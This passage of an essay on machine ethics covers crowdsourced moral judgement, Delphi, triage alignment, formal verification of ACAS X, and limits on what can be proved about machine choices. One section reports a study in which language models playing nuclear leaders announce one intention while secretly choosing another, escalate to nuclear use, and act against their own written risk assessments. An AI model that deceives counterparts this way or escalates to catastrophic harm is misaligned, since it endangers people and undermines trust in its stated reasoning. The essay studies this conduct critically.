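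The individual models may well have been poor, because visitors supplied only about 14 comparisons each. In a test on simulated voters with known weights, the method found the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent of the time with 100. It seems to work better with fewer voters who each answer more comparisons. In a later project to distribute donated food in Pittsburgh, many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted about 90 per cent of their choices.

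A more basic problem is that the website's scenes include no probabilities or degrees of injury. The cyclist's three options can't be entered into the system, because the outcome of each is uncertain and everyone might escape unhurt. The scenes do include gender and profession, which a car can't reliably detect and arguably shouldn't consider.

Some of the public's preferences would also be illegal to apply in Germany. In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT laboratory whose researchers ran the Moral Machine, contrasts the German commission's rule against choosing victims by age with a web poll in which people favoured saving children over adults. A system that learned and applied this preference would break the German rule. The people polled also accepted sacrificing one person to save a greater number, but didn't want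 the government to regulate that decision, so they might have objected to a car that applied their answers.

### Delphi, a model of everyday verdicts

The Moral Machine's voters could only choose between outcomes described by a fixed set of 23 features. Delphi, a research system, accepted any situation a user could type. To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) took a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations.

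Delphi could take some account of context. It rated "killing a bear" as wrong, killing one to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. A filter that blocked every mention of killing would have rejected the second case too. On examples from the same collection that it hadn't seen in training, Delphi agreed with the people who labelled them 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model that is long obsolete.

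Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, looked at who those people were. All of the source datasets took at least some of their material from Reddit, an online forum, and three relied heavily on a section where users ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Where the datasets recorded the paid annotators' demographics, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and American. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that the judgements mainly reflect English-speaking cultures in the United States. Talat and colleagues also found that some of the judgements weren't moral ones. For instance, Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice.

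Agreement with people's verdicts also doesn't show which principle, if any, a model has learned. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), an outside study of Delphi, points out that people with opposed moral theories can agree that killing four people is worse than killing one. Someone who judges acts by rules might add that both are wrong, while someone who judges by consequences might accept killing one if it prevents the four deaths. A model trained only on the comparison could have learned either principle. The difference would appear only in a case that forced a choice between them, such as the cyclist's.

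### Whether popular opinion has moral authority

The main objection to both systems is that what most people think is right may be wrong. Talat and colleagues illustrate this with a contest, described in a 1907 article by Francis Galton, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Averaging works there because the ox has a true weight, and guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. There is no comparable measurement to check an average moral opinion against, so Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat the two alike. They add that in parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and that a model trained on crowdsourced opinion could inherit them.

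Noothigattu and colleagues argue that an approximation of the true ethical principles that society accepts may be the best anyone can do for now. Ethicists have debated those principles for centuries without agreeing, and the designers of self-driving cars can't wait until they do. The paper also quotes a hope that individual mistakes will cancel out when many people's views are combined. This is plausible for careless answers, but a prejudice that most voters share will remain however many of them vote.

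Jiang and colleagues rely on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics has to "work from both ends". We sometimes correct a theory because it conflicts with common sense, and sometimes correct common sense because it conflicts with the requirements of justice. Delphi was meant to supply the common sense. Rawls's view is a good defence of collecting people's judgements, but a weaker defence of using them to make decisions before somebody has supplied the theory.

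Talat and colleagues think such a system makes moral decisions whether or not its builders intend it to. A survey of what Americans think of a practice describes their morals, but a program that returns "it's wrong" for a new situation gives its user an instruction. They also complain that nobody can argue with it. People abolished slavery partly by disputing what most of their neighbours believed, and a model fitted to those neighbours' views would have given the dissenters no way to reply. The people who supplied the original verdicts have no control over the system's new ones, so it isn't clear who should answer for the new verdicts.

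The complaint about argument seems much stronger against Delphi than against the voting system. Nobody can read a moral position in the 11 billion adjustable numbers of Delphi's language model. The voting system has only 23 weights, so a manufacturer could publish them, critics could object to the one for elderly men, and the public could vote again. If nobody asks the public, the carmaker's engineers will set the weights, and they have no special moral authority either.

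Talat and colleagues would prefer to avoid the need for such a judge. They think much of AI safety could work like a seat belt, which protects people without understanding ethics. That is sensible for most of a car's design, and better brakes might have kept the cyclist out of danger. But once the car has only three dangerous options, its software will have some basis for choosing between victims, a choice seat belts don't make.

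### Learning from a trusted medic

Another reply to the objection about authority is to learn from fewer people with more expertise. DARPA, the US military's research agency, took this approach in its In the Moment programme, which tries to align triage algorithms with the decision styles of trusted medical staff. The approach aims for the third sense of "morally satisfactory", a choice at least as good as a competent human's, and doesn't require medics to agree on a moral theory.

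*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows how to express a decision style in a form that a machine can learn. Its dataset consists of triage scenarios, each with some background, a question and several possible answers. Labels show whether an answer reflects a high or low level of a decision-maker's attribute, such as risk aversion. The attributes came from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts about how they make decisions. The researchers give a language model a target, such as high risk aversion, and score it by whether it picks the answer with that label.

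A hypothetical case shows why the scoring takes this form. A medic has time to treat only one of two soldiers. The first is bleeding from the leg. He will almost certainly live if she treats him and has some chance of surviving if she doesn't. The second has a chest wound and will certainly die unless she attempts a difficult procedure, which might save him. Two competent medics could reasonably choose differently, so there may be no correct answer to score against, but there is still an answer that a cautious medic would give.

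*DecisionFlow* (2025) also tests language models on military triage, with targets that include both high and low levels of adherence to protocol, fairness (impartiality between patients) and risk aversion. A model that perfectly matched the low-fairness target would get full marks for alignment, but few patients would call its choices satisfactory. Alignment here means only that the model reproduces a style of decision-making, and somebody still has to decide whether that style is good.

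A high score also wouldn't show that medics are willing to delegate. A medic might refuse to hand over casualties to a machine that shares her attitude to risk because she doubts that it can recognise a collapsed lung. She might also trust a machine with a different style if its patients survived. To find out, researchers would need to show professionals the decisions of several unnamed decision-makers, some human and some not, and ask which they would put in charge. Watching whom they put in charge during an exercise would be more convincing, because people can easily say they would trust someone without having to act on it.

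### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Current language models learn a broader kind of judgement from people. Developers train them on a large amount of human writing, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains them on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer careful and peaceful answers, the model will tend to give them. It is unclear whether this tendency would last in a crisis where restraint has serious drawbacks.

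In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's action, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options without numbers, but Payne scored them on a scale where surrender is −95, doing nothing aggressive is 0, the first use of nuclear weapons is 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

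The simulation also included accidents. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being carried out one to three steps more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell that the escalation was an accident.

The table shows how often each model reached each level, out of 14 appearances.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
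|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession, and when models de-escalated at all, they only reduced their level of violence.

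The most important result for crisis choices is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. In the nine games without one, its median peak was 175, which is nuclear posturing, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In one game against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signals in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. In the games with a deadline, its median peak was 900. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline.

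Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI can establish this. His explanation fits GPT-5.2's repeated attempts to limit its strikes to military targets even when it escalated. But the deadlines came with different scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the stakes may explain part of the difference. The percentages are also rough because there were only 21 games.

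The rules may also have encouraged aggression. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models' instructions described one leader as having a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. A human player who wanted to win might also have refused to make concessions. Payne had no human players, so his results can't show that the models were worse than people would have been. He does cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected what they did. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so neither study shows what the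 latest ones would do.

### Good advice and good action

In Payne's simulation, the models' written assessments were often better than their actions, so an examiner who read only the assessments might have given all three models high marks. In one game, Claude wrote, "I may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation," and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. Before the final turn of another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's repeated false alarms might hide a real attack, but it still predicted something milder, and the opponent attacked. GPT-5.2 described one strike as "controlled" and "strictly limited" in the same turn that an accident turned it into all-out war.

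This matters because most tests of learned moral judgement are written tests. Delphi judged the bear case from a written description, the triage datasets ask for a choice from a list, and the Moral Machine's visitors could take as long as they liked. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted in virtual reality than when they read about the same dilemmas. Engineers who train a machine on written answers are therefore teaching it what people say they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. For the cyclist, this may be an improvement, since a considered answer is probably better than a panicked swerve. But it makes the machine's verdicts harder to compare with the choices a competent driver makes on the road.

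When a machine judges a written description, its verdict also depends on the wording. The verdict should change if a man kills a bear to please a child instead of to save one, but not if "the car hits the cyclist" becomes "the cyclist is struck". Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi was sometimes inconsistent. The right test is to write each case in many equivalent ways and count how often the verdict changes. If it changes in 10 per cent of them, the person who phrases the question sometimes determines the verdict.

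Wording can also change what counts as doing nothing. A model that tends towards inaction might refuse to steer a car towards anybody, which could resemble GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without a deadline. Restraint is usually good in a nuclear power, but in a moving car "take no action" means hitting the cyclist at 50 km/h, and braking counts as an action even though most people would hardly think of it as one. A designer who wants a cautious model has to specify which option is cautious, because a general tendency to avoid harm doesn't determine that.

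Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns in the story, but within each turn the model could write several paragraphs before it acted. In all, the models wrote about 780,000 words, or more than 2,000 per turn, whereas the car has perhaps a second to act. The voting system suits the car better because it does all its slow work before the car leaves the factory. A carmaker could also have a language model judge thousands of cases in advance, then fit a simpler model to those judgements for the car to use. The car would then be two steps removed from the people whose judgement it was supposed to have learned, and each step could add errors.

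### Cases unlike the training cases

Most crises will differ in some way from every case in the training data. What can a learned judge guarantee about them?

The voting system can offer a logical guarantee that it will never switch between two options because a third has disappeared, in any case that its features can describe. Its choices can still be wrong, even though they are consistent in this way. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest adding legal and ethical principles over time and falling back on the vote when the principles don't decide the case. A rule layer could then logically guarantee that certain options are excluded, and the voting system would choose among the rest without adding to that guarantee.

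A probabilistic guarantee is possible only for cases that resemble the test cases. Delphi's score of 92.8 per cent means that it erred in about one in 14 examples from its own collection. If one in 1,000 of those examples had been about an emergency, Delphi could have been wrong about every emergency and still scored 92.8 per cent. To set an upper limit on the failure rate in crises, testers would need a large and representative sample of crises, and it is hard to see how anyone could draw a representative sample of unexpected cases.

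A rate measured under one set of conditions can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour under another. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances in games without a deadline and in 100 per cent with one, though the two countries and their arsenals were the same. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have had no warning of the increase, and there could be other conditions that nobody has yet thought to vary.

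Guaranteeing that a system will do better than people is somewhat easier, because people also do badly in unfamiliar situations. A system that learned its judgement from people could be wrong in a fifth of unfamiliar cases and still do better than drivers. But testers would have to test both on the same cases, with the same one second to act, and agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. They couldn't measure success by agreement with a panel of people, because that would make people the better judges by definition.

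Engineers can limit the damage by having the machine detect cases unlike its training data and switch to a fixed default. This helps if the machine detects them in time, but a scene it misreads may appear to match that data. The default must also be safe. A triage program can refer the case to a medic, but the obvious default for the car is to brake in its lane, which leaves the cyclist with a 0.40 chance of serious injury.

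## What can be proved about a machine's choices in advance

Testers can't draw a representative sample of unexpected crises, but they wouldn't need one if engineers could prove that the machine behaves properly in all of them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every situation the model covers. Engineers mostly do this in one of two ways. In model checking, a program searches every state the model can reach for one where the property fails. In theorem proving, people and software derive the property from the model's equations. Theorem proving works even when the model has infinitely many states, as it does for an aircraft that can be at any height.

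The aircraft that ranks emergency landing sites is an easy case for a model checker because its four sites, each available or not, make only 15 combinations with at least one site. Dennis and Fisher used the checker to go through these combinations and confirmed that the aircraft lands at a site only if no higher-ranked site is available. For example, it lands on the public road only if there is no empty field.

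### Proofs about priorities

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had earlier checked a harder case, in which another aircraft approaches an uncrewed one head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn. If the intruder matches the turn, the agent has no approved plan left and requests new ones from a planner. The planner labels each plan with the principles it might break, using higher numbers for more serious breaches.

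| Plan | Principles at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | turn right to avoid a collision (2) |
| Return to base | do not hit aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | 500-foot rule (2), do not hit objects on the ground (3), do not hit aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left, and if that fails too, it returns to base. The researchers proved that whenever the agent chooses a plan that breaks a principle, every other plan it hasn't yet tried breaks one at least as serious. The checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. It explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property.

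This is a logical guarantee, but it only covers obedience to the ranking, and it would hold just as well for a terrible ranking. Another of the paper's scenarios shows this. An aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a crewed aircraft. The agent turns left. But the paper's code listing numbers the principles in reverse, presumably by mistake, so that damaging itself is the worst thing the aircraft can do and hitting a crewed aircraft is the least serious. An agent that followed the listing literally would carry straight on and still satisfy the property, because both other plans break a principle ranked worse in the reversed list.

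The guarantee also depends on the planner's labels. In this version of the emergency landing, the field with power lines breaks an extra principle against hitting objects on the ground, so the road ranks higher. In the later version the two sites rank equally, yet both versions could pass the same check. Dennis and colleagues wrote the planners by hand for each scenario, and assumed that the designers know every context the aircraft can be in and that it is in only one at a time. These assumptions are optimistic for an agent meant to deal with unforeseen circumstances.

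*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* applied the same method to a consequence engine like the one meant to keep small robots out of a hole. The researchers checked the engine by itself, without modelling any particular surroundings. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls in, the robot falls in, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 for all four together. In every case, the engine selected an action that would put the human in the hole only when all the other actions would too.

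Before that, they had placed a robot and two simulated humans on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. They could not prove that no human ever falls in, because one sometimes does when the hole lies between the robot and the person who needs help. They did prove, for each human, that the person doesn't fall in if the robot believes they are in danger and believes it has a safe path to them. Using a second program, which calculates probabilities, they found that the first human never falls in and the second falls in 71.9 per cent of the time. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there it often couldn't reach the second human. The robot had exactly the priorities its designers wanted, but somebody usually fell in because those priorities didn't make it stay close enough to help.

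Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking both that the machine follows its ethical rules and that the rules give the right answer in particular scenarios. Using the second kind of check, they tried to verify that the smart home always evacuates the house in a fire, by day or by night, and found that it did not. This kind of check is valuable, but it covers only the scenarios someone has thought to test.

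### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Verification has gone furthest for simple, undisputed properties. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners. It tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. There are 16 such advisories, plus "clear of conflict", which means the pilot need do nothing. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

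Its designers treated the choice of advice as a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of decisions with uncertain results. The model lists the possible states of an encounter, such as the distance between the aircraft and their vertical speeds, and gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each advisory. The value of advisory *a* in state *s* is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

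Here r is the immediate reward or penalty, s′ is a possible next state, and the last term is the value of the best advisory a′ in that state. A computer calculates these values before any flight and stores them in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current state, interpolates between the nearest entries and picks the advisory with the highest value.

A near-collision carries a large penalty, and an advisory carries a small one because pilots won't tolerate a system that keeps interrupting them. Suppose the penalties are 1,000 and 1. If the chance of a near-collision is 0.05 per cent with silence and 0.01 per cent with a "climb" advisory, silence scores −0.5 and climbing scores −1.1, so the system stays silent. If both chances are ten times higher, silence scores −5 and climbing scores −2, so the system tells the pilot to climb. With these invented penalties, the system issues an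 advisory only if it cuts the chance of a near-collision by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The table comes from a calculation of consequences, and its designers accept a small risk of disaster in return for fewer alarms. The calculation does not settle whether a particular piece of advice is safe.

### Proving when the advice is safe

Nobody could verify the table entry by entry. It divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, which produce at least half a trillion cases according to Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. The verifiers took a different route, which Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe in three steps:

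1. Work out from the physics of flight a "safe region" for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near-collision.
2. Prove that the safe region really is safe.
3. Compare the table's advice with the safe regions.

A head-on encounter illustrates the first step. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 500 knots, and one pilot hears "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", which is *v* = 25 feet per second. The model assumes that she accelerates upwards by at least a quarter of gravity, so *a* is about 8 feet per second squared. She must gain 100 feet before the intruder comes within 500 feet, which takes

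100/v + v/(2a) ≈ 4.0 + 1.6 = 5.6 seconds

The answer gets much worse if the pilot doesn't respond at once. The model allows her five seconds to react, and in the worst case she accelerates downwards at a third of g during that time.

| Pilot's behaviour | Time needed | Distance at which the advice must come |
|---|---|---|
| Responds at once | 5.6 seconds | 5,200 feet |
| Flies level for 5 seconds first | 10.6 seconds | 9,400 feet |
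| Accelerates downwards for 5 seconds first | about 30 seconds | about 25,600 feet |

For the second step, the researchers used a theorem prover to cover all positions and speeds at once. They proved that no near-collision will occur if every advisory passes the safe-region test when the system issues it. This holds no matter how many advisories follow or how much faster than required the pilot climbs.

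The third step found parts of the table that are provably safe, as well as counterexamples in which following the table's advice could lead to a near-collision. The researchers reported the counterexamples to the ACAS X developers, but not every counterexample is a fault. Suppose a pilot is flying level 150 feet below an intruder when she receives an advisory not to climb faster than 500 feet per minute. She can obey by climbing at exactly that rate, which brings her within 100 feet of the intruder's height in six seconds. The first analysis counts this advice as unsafe because it requires each advisory to be safe if the pilot follows it forever, but ACAS X might have issued a stronger advisory three seconds later.

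Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore also accepted advice that a later advisory could still correct. Some conflicts between the table and the theorem remained, and they report that the new analysis led to "very relevant unexpected behaviors". Finding these may be the most practical benefit of the verification, because even engineers who distrust the proof's assumptions can examine a specific encounter where the advice looks dangerous and decide whether to change the table.

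The proof assumes that the sensors are perfect, neither aircraft turns, the intruder never changes its vertical speed, and the pilot follows the system's advice. (Before the 2002 collision over Überlingen, an older system and air traffic control had given conflicting advice.) Jeannin and colleagues justify assuming straight flight by noting that most planes fly straight most of the time, but a pilot who has just noticed another aircraft ahead is less likely than usual to do so.

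Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre, even in ways that make a collision more likely. They proved that from certain states the pilot always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision. The intruder's acceleration must still stay within a limit that the pilot's aircraft can overcome, because no strategy can reliably escape a more agile aircraft that keeps closing in. The result covers far more intruder behaviour than the earlier one, but it offers less reassurance because it shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists, not that every pilot who obeys the advisory will be safe.

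### A choice that no program can always get right

Other researchers have tried to prove that certain guarantees are impossible. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, imagine an engineer with a criminal past who delivers software for a railway switch. The software may be harmless, or it may contain a hidden instruction that will one day send a train into a group of workers. She gives the complete code to a robot guard, which must release her if the code is harmless and detain her if it is malicious. The code determines which choice is right, but no program can always work out the right choice from the code.

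The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case:

1. Suppose that a program H could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input.
2. Use H to build a program D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. If it does, D runs forever. If it doesn't, D stops.
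3. Now give D its own text. If D stops, then it runs forever, and if it runs forever, then it stops.
4. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

A program that could always detect the engineer's hidden instruction could also solve the halting problem. She could write software that runs another program for one step per symbol in the software's input, and diverts the train only if that program stops within those steps. Each run is short, but there is an input that diverts the train if and only if the other program would eventually stop, and nobody has a general method for finding that out. So even if she promises that her software is fast, the robot still can't always detect the instruction.

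The mathematics is sound, and it rules out a logical guarantee that a robot will make the best available choice whenever that choice depends on what arbitrary software will do. Englert and colleagues conclude more broadly that autonomous weapons "cannot always act morally", and they support calls for a ban. This broader argument is less convincing, because "always" here covers every program that anyone could write. They concede that the difficult cases may be rare and artificial, and they do not claim that a human guard would do better. A weapon that failed in only one case out of a trillion would still lack the logical guarantee, but such a low failure rate would be a poor reason to send soldiers instead.

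The robot could also avoid the problem by refusing any software that doesn't come with a proof that it is safe. Checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that always ends. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to supply such proofs. But an honest engineer who can't prove her software safe stays in custody, so the policy sometimes wrongs the engineer to protect the workers. That might be acceptable if the robot only rejected her software, but it's much harder to accept if she is locked up.

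A crisis is usually very different from the engineer's case. The car has three options and about a second to choose, and its decision doesn't require predicting what an unlimited program will eventually do. Real computers also have limited memory, which makes a complete check possible in theory, though the calculation may be too long for anyone to finish. A switch controller with 300 bits of memory can be in at most 2³⁰⁰ states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

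### The drone that can't make up its mind

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem differently. The example is a drone that has learned its moral principles from data. It is about to strike an airbase when civilians appear beside the target, so it has to reconsider. Passamonti argues that no separate checking program can tell in advance whether the drone will reach a new decision or go on calculating forever. If it never finishes, it will carry out its previous decision and bomb the civilians without having chosen to.

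An engineer can use a timer to keep the drone from calculating indefinitely. If the drone hasn't confirmed the strike within half a second of seeing the civilians, it aborts. The timer interrupts the calculation, so nobody needs to predict whether it would have ended. Turing's theorem shows that no single method can determine whether every program will stop, but people can easily prove that many particular programs do. An ordinary neural network, the most likely kind of learned system, performs a fixed number of multiplications and then produces an answer.

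Passamonti also points out that nobody can read the principles such a system has learned. This is a much better reason to worry, but it concerns which answer the drone gives, not whether it gives one. He requires a moral agent to decide anew in all circumstances and in time, and says a human operator would always do so. But people sometimes freeze in emergencies, so by this standard many of them aren't moral agents either. He limits his conclusion to machines that learn their principles from data, and leaves open whether it also applies to machines whose principles people wrote.

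The timer still needs a safe default. The drone has one because it can abort the strike, but the car in the cyclist example does not.

### Too many combinations to check

Even when a program is certain to find the best choice eventually, it may take too long. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) classifies moral problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows as the problems get larger. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and intractable if it grows exponentially, for example by doubling with every added item.

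Stenseke's introductory example is a salad bar. If the ingredients don't affect each other, you can judge each one separately, and 30 ingredients take 30 judgements. But two delicious ingredients may be horrible together, so to be certain of finding the best salad you would have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, salads, which would take about 34 years to consider at one per second.

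A rescue robot might face the same problem with 30 people under a collapsed building. Digging for one person can bury another, so the robot has to assess each possible group of people to rescue and can't score each rescue separately. A computer that assessed a million groups per second would need about 18 minutes to go through all of them. With 50 people, it would need about 36 years.

Stenseke finds such difficulties in all three main families of ethical theory. Consequence-based ethics requires choosing among combinations of actions and working out what causes what, often with only a partial view of the world. Rule-based ethics can require logical reasoning that is intractable or even undecidable, especially when the rules are very general. Virtue ethics, which judges agents by their character, suits machines that learn from experience, but learning can take an impractical amount of data.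 Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and that designers must accept an answer the machine can compute in time instead of the best one.

This seems right for a machine that is supposed to find the best available choice in any situation. But classifications of this kind usually describe the worst case as problems grow without limit, and a crisis often restricts the problem. If the robot has time to reach at most three of the 30 people, it has only 4,525 groups to consider, which takes a computer a few milliseconds. The car in the cyclist example has only three options, partly because somebody has simplified the problem. A real car could steer and brake in countless slightly different ways, and a planner that compares a few hundred paths might miss the best one.

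ACAS X meets the time limit by doing most of its calculation in advance. This works because a few variables are enough to describe an encounter. If each of five variables can take 20 values, there are 3.2 million states. Describing a second intruding aircraft might take three more variables, which would raise the number to 25.6 billion. Designers then have to use shortcuts, which the proofs often don't cover. For example, ACAS X has a special advisory for encounters with several aircraft, but Jeannin and colleagues left it out of their proofs.

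Complexity also affects some senses of "morally satisfactory" more than others. Checking whether a proposed action breaks any of ten precise rules takes ten checks, no matter how many other actions are possible, while finding the best action may require comparing all of them. A competent human must consider the same combinations with a slower brain, so complexity gives no reason to expect machines to do worse than people. Stenseke thinks the limits apply to human morality as well.

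### Raising the odds

Stenseke cites Miles Brundage as a less formal predecessor. Brundage argued in 2014, without relying on a theorem, that machine ethics can raise the odds of ethical behaviour but can't guarantee it. His reasons were that a machine has limited knowledge and computing power in a complicated world, and that the moral views it is supposed to follow conflict with each other and have exceptions nobody has managed to write down.

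This is persuasive about machines that have to deal with every kind of moral problem, but less so about a machine with a narrow one. The rule "stay 500 feet apart" has few moral exceptions, and the proofs about ACAS X guarantee that separation under the stated assumptions. They can do so because they leave out nearly everything that makes ethics difficult, such as having to decide which aircraft deserves to survive.

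The positive half of Brundage's claim also needs evidence, because an ethical module can lower the odds of a morally satisfactory choice. The smart home would presumably have evacuated its residents if nobody had given it the principle of double effect. Trials would have to show whether a particular module helps, and the results could differ from one kind of emergency to another.

### Controllers that learn

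Machines that learn their behaviour from data are harder to verify than any of these. Dennis and Fisher think that current methods may be unable to formally verify purely learned ethics, and that any results tend to be probabilities resting on strong assumptions. Machines that learn explicit rules are easier to verify, because engineers can check the rules in the usual way. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a machine could also recheck itself against standard scenarios whenever its rules change, and raise an alarm if its users' preferences had led it to unacceptable choices.

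Another possibility is to verify something other than the learned part. Jeannin and colleagues suggest that their approach could work for systems designed by machine learning, because the safe regions don't depend on how anybody produced the advice. Suppose a neural network replaced the ACAS X table. The system could work like this:

1. The network proposes an advisory.
2. A formula tests whether the aircraft is in that advisory's safe region.
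3. If it is, the system issues the advisory. If it isn't, the system keeps the current one.

This is a rule layer like Arkin's governor, but it has the advantage of never running out of permissible options. Each advisory that passes the test is safe to follow forever, so the current one always remains available. If the encounter begins in a safe region and the model's assumptions hold, no near-collision will occur even if the network is wrong about everything, and its mistakes will only make the pilot climb unnecessarily.

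The formula also has to be fast enough to use in flight. The most natural formula for a safe region refers to every future moment, which makes the proof easier but the formula slow to evaluate. An equivalent version divides the encounter into a few cases that a computer can check almost at once. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses these two ACAS X formulas as an example of proved refactoring, in which engineers replace one version of a model with another and prove that the new version keeps the properties they need. This is useful because engineers constantly change their software, and a proof about one version may not apply to the next.

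A car could use the same kind of layer to ensure it can always stop in time. At 50 km/h, a car that takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 17 metres. An engineer could prove that it never hits a stationary object detected further away than that. But the cyclist has fallen too close for braking alone to remove the danger, so the case starts outside the safe region and the theorem doesn't apply. The same is true of two aircraft that are already too close to avoid each other. Proofs of this kind are much more useful for keeping a machine out of a crisis than for deciding what it should do in one.

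### From the model to the road

Each theorem here guarantees a property only if its assumptions hold. On wet leaves, the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared and need about 27 metres to stop. It would then hit an object 20 metres away, even though the proof would still be correct, since the proof assumes stronger braking.

The gap was large for the robots near the hole. In the verified model, the first of the two humans never falls in. In the earlier laboratory trials with two robots in danger, the rescuer saved neither in 14 of 33 runs. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* attributes the differences mainly to the model's much cruder setting, in which the robot could cross the whole grid in one step and the humans moved at random instead of heading steadily for the hole. The model was good enough to check the engine's priorities but not to predict how many would be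 saved.

What a proof can provide in the physical world is a limit on the probability of failure. If a near-collision is impossible while all the assumptions hold, then

P(near-collision) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails)

Suppose that in an encounter the pilot responds too slowly 1 per cent of the time, the sensors are badly wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, and the intruder manoeuvres outside the model 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a near-collision is then at most 6.1 per cent. The true figure is probably far lower, because most slow responses don't end in disaster. Most of the 6.1 per cent comes from the intruder's behaviour, so that is the assumption most worth relaxing, as Cleaveland and colleagues did.

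In this way, a logical guarantee about a model becomes a probabilistic guarantee about a machine. This also makes testing easier, since engineers can measure braking and sensor errors on thousands of ordinary trips without waiting for an emergency. But the guarantee depends on the error rate in emergencies, and a sensor that almost never misses an upright cyclist may miss one lying in the road much more often.

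## Dilemmas in which every option wrongs someone

With perfect sensors, unlimited computing power and exact figures for every risk, the car could predict precisely what each option would do, but it would still have to endanger somebody. Philosophers disagree about whether it could choose perfectly and still do wrong.

In a strict moral dilemma, every available option violates a binding moral requirement. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) distinguishes this from not knowing which option is right. If a self-driving car can't tell a cyclist from a bin bag, a better sensor would help it find the right option, if there is one, but wouldn't help in a strict dilemma, where every option is wrong.

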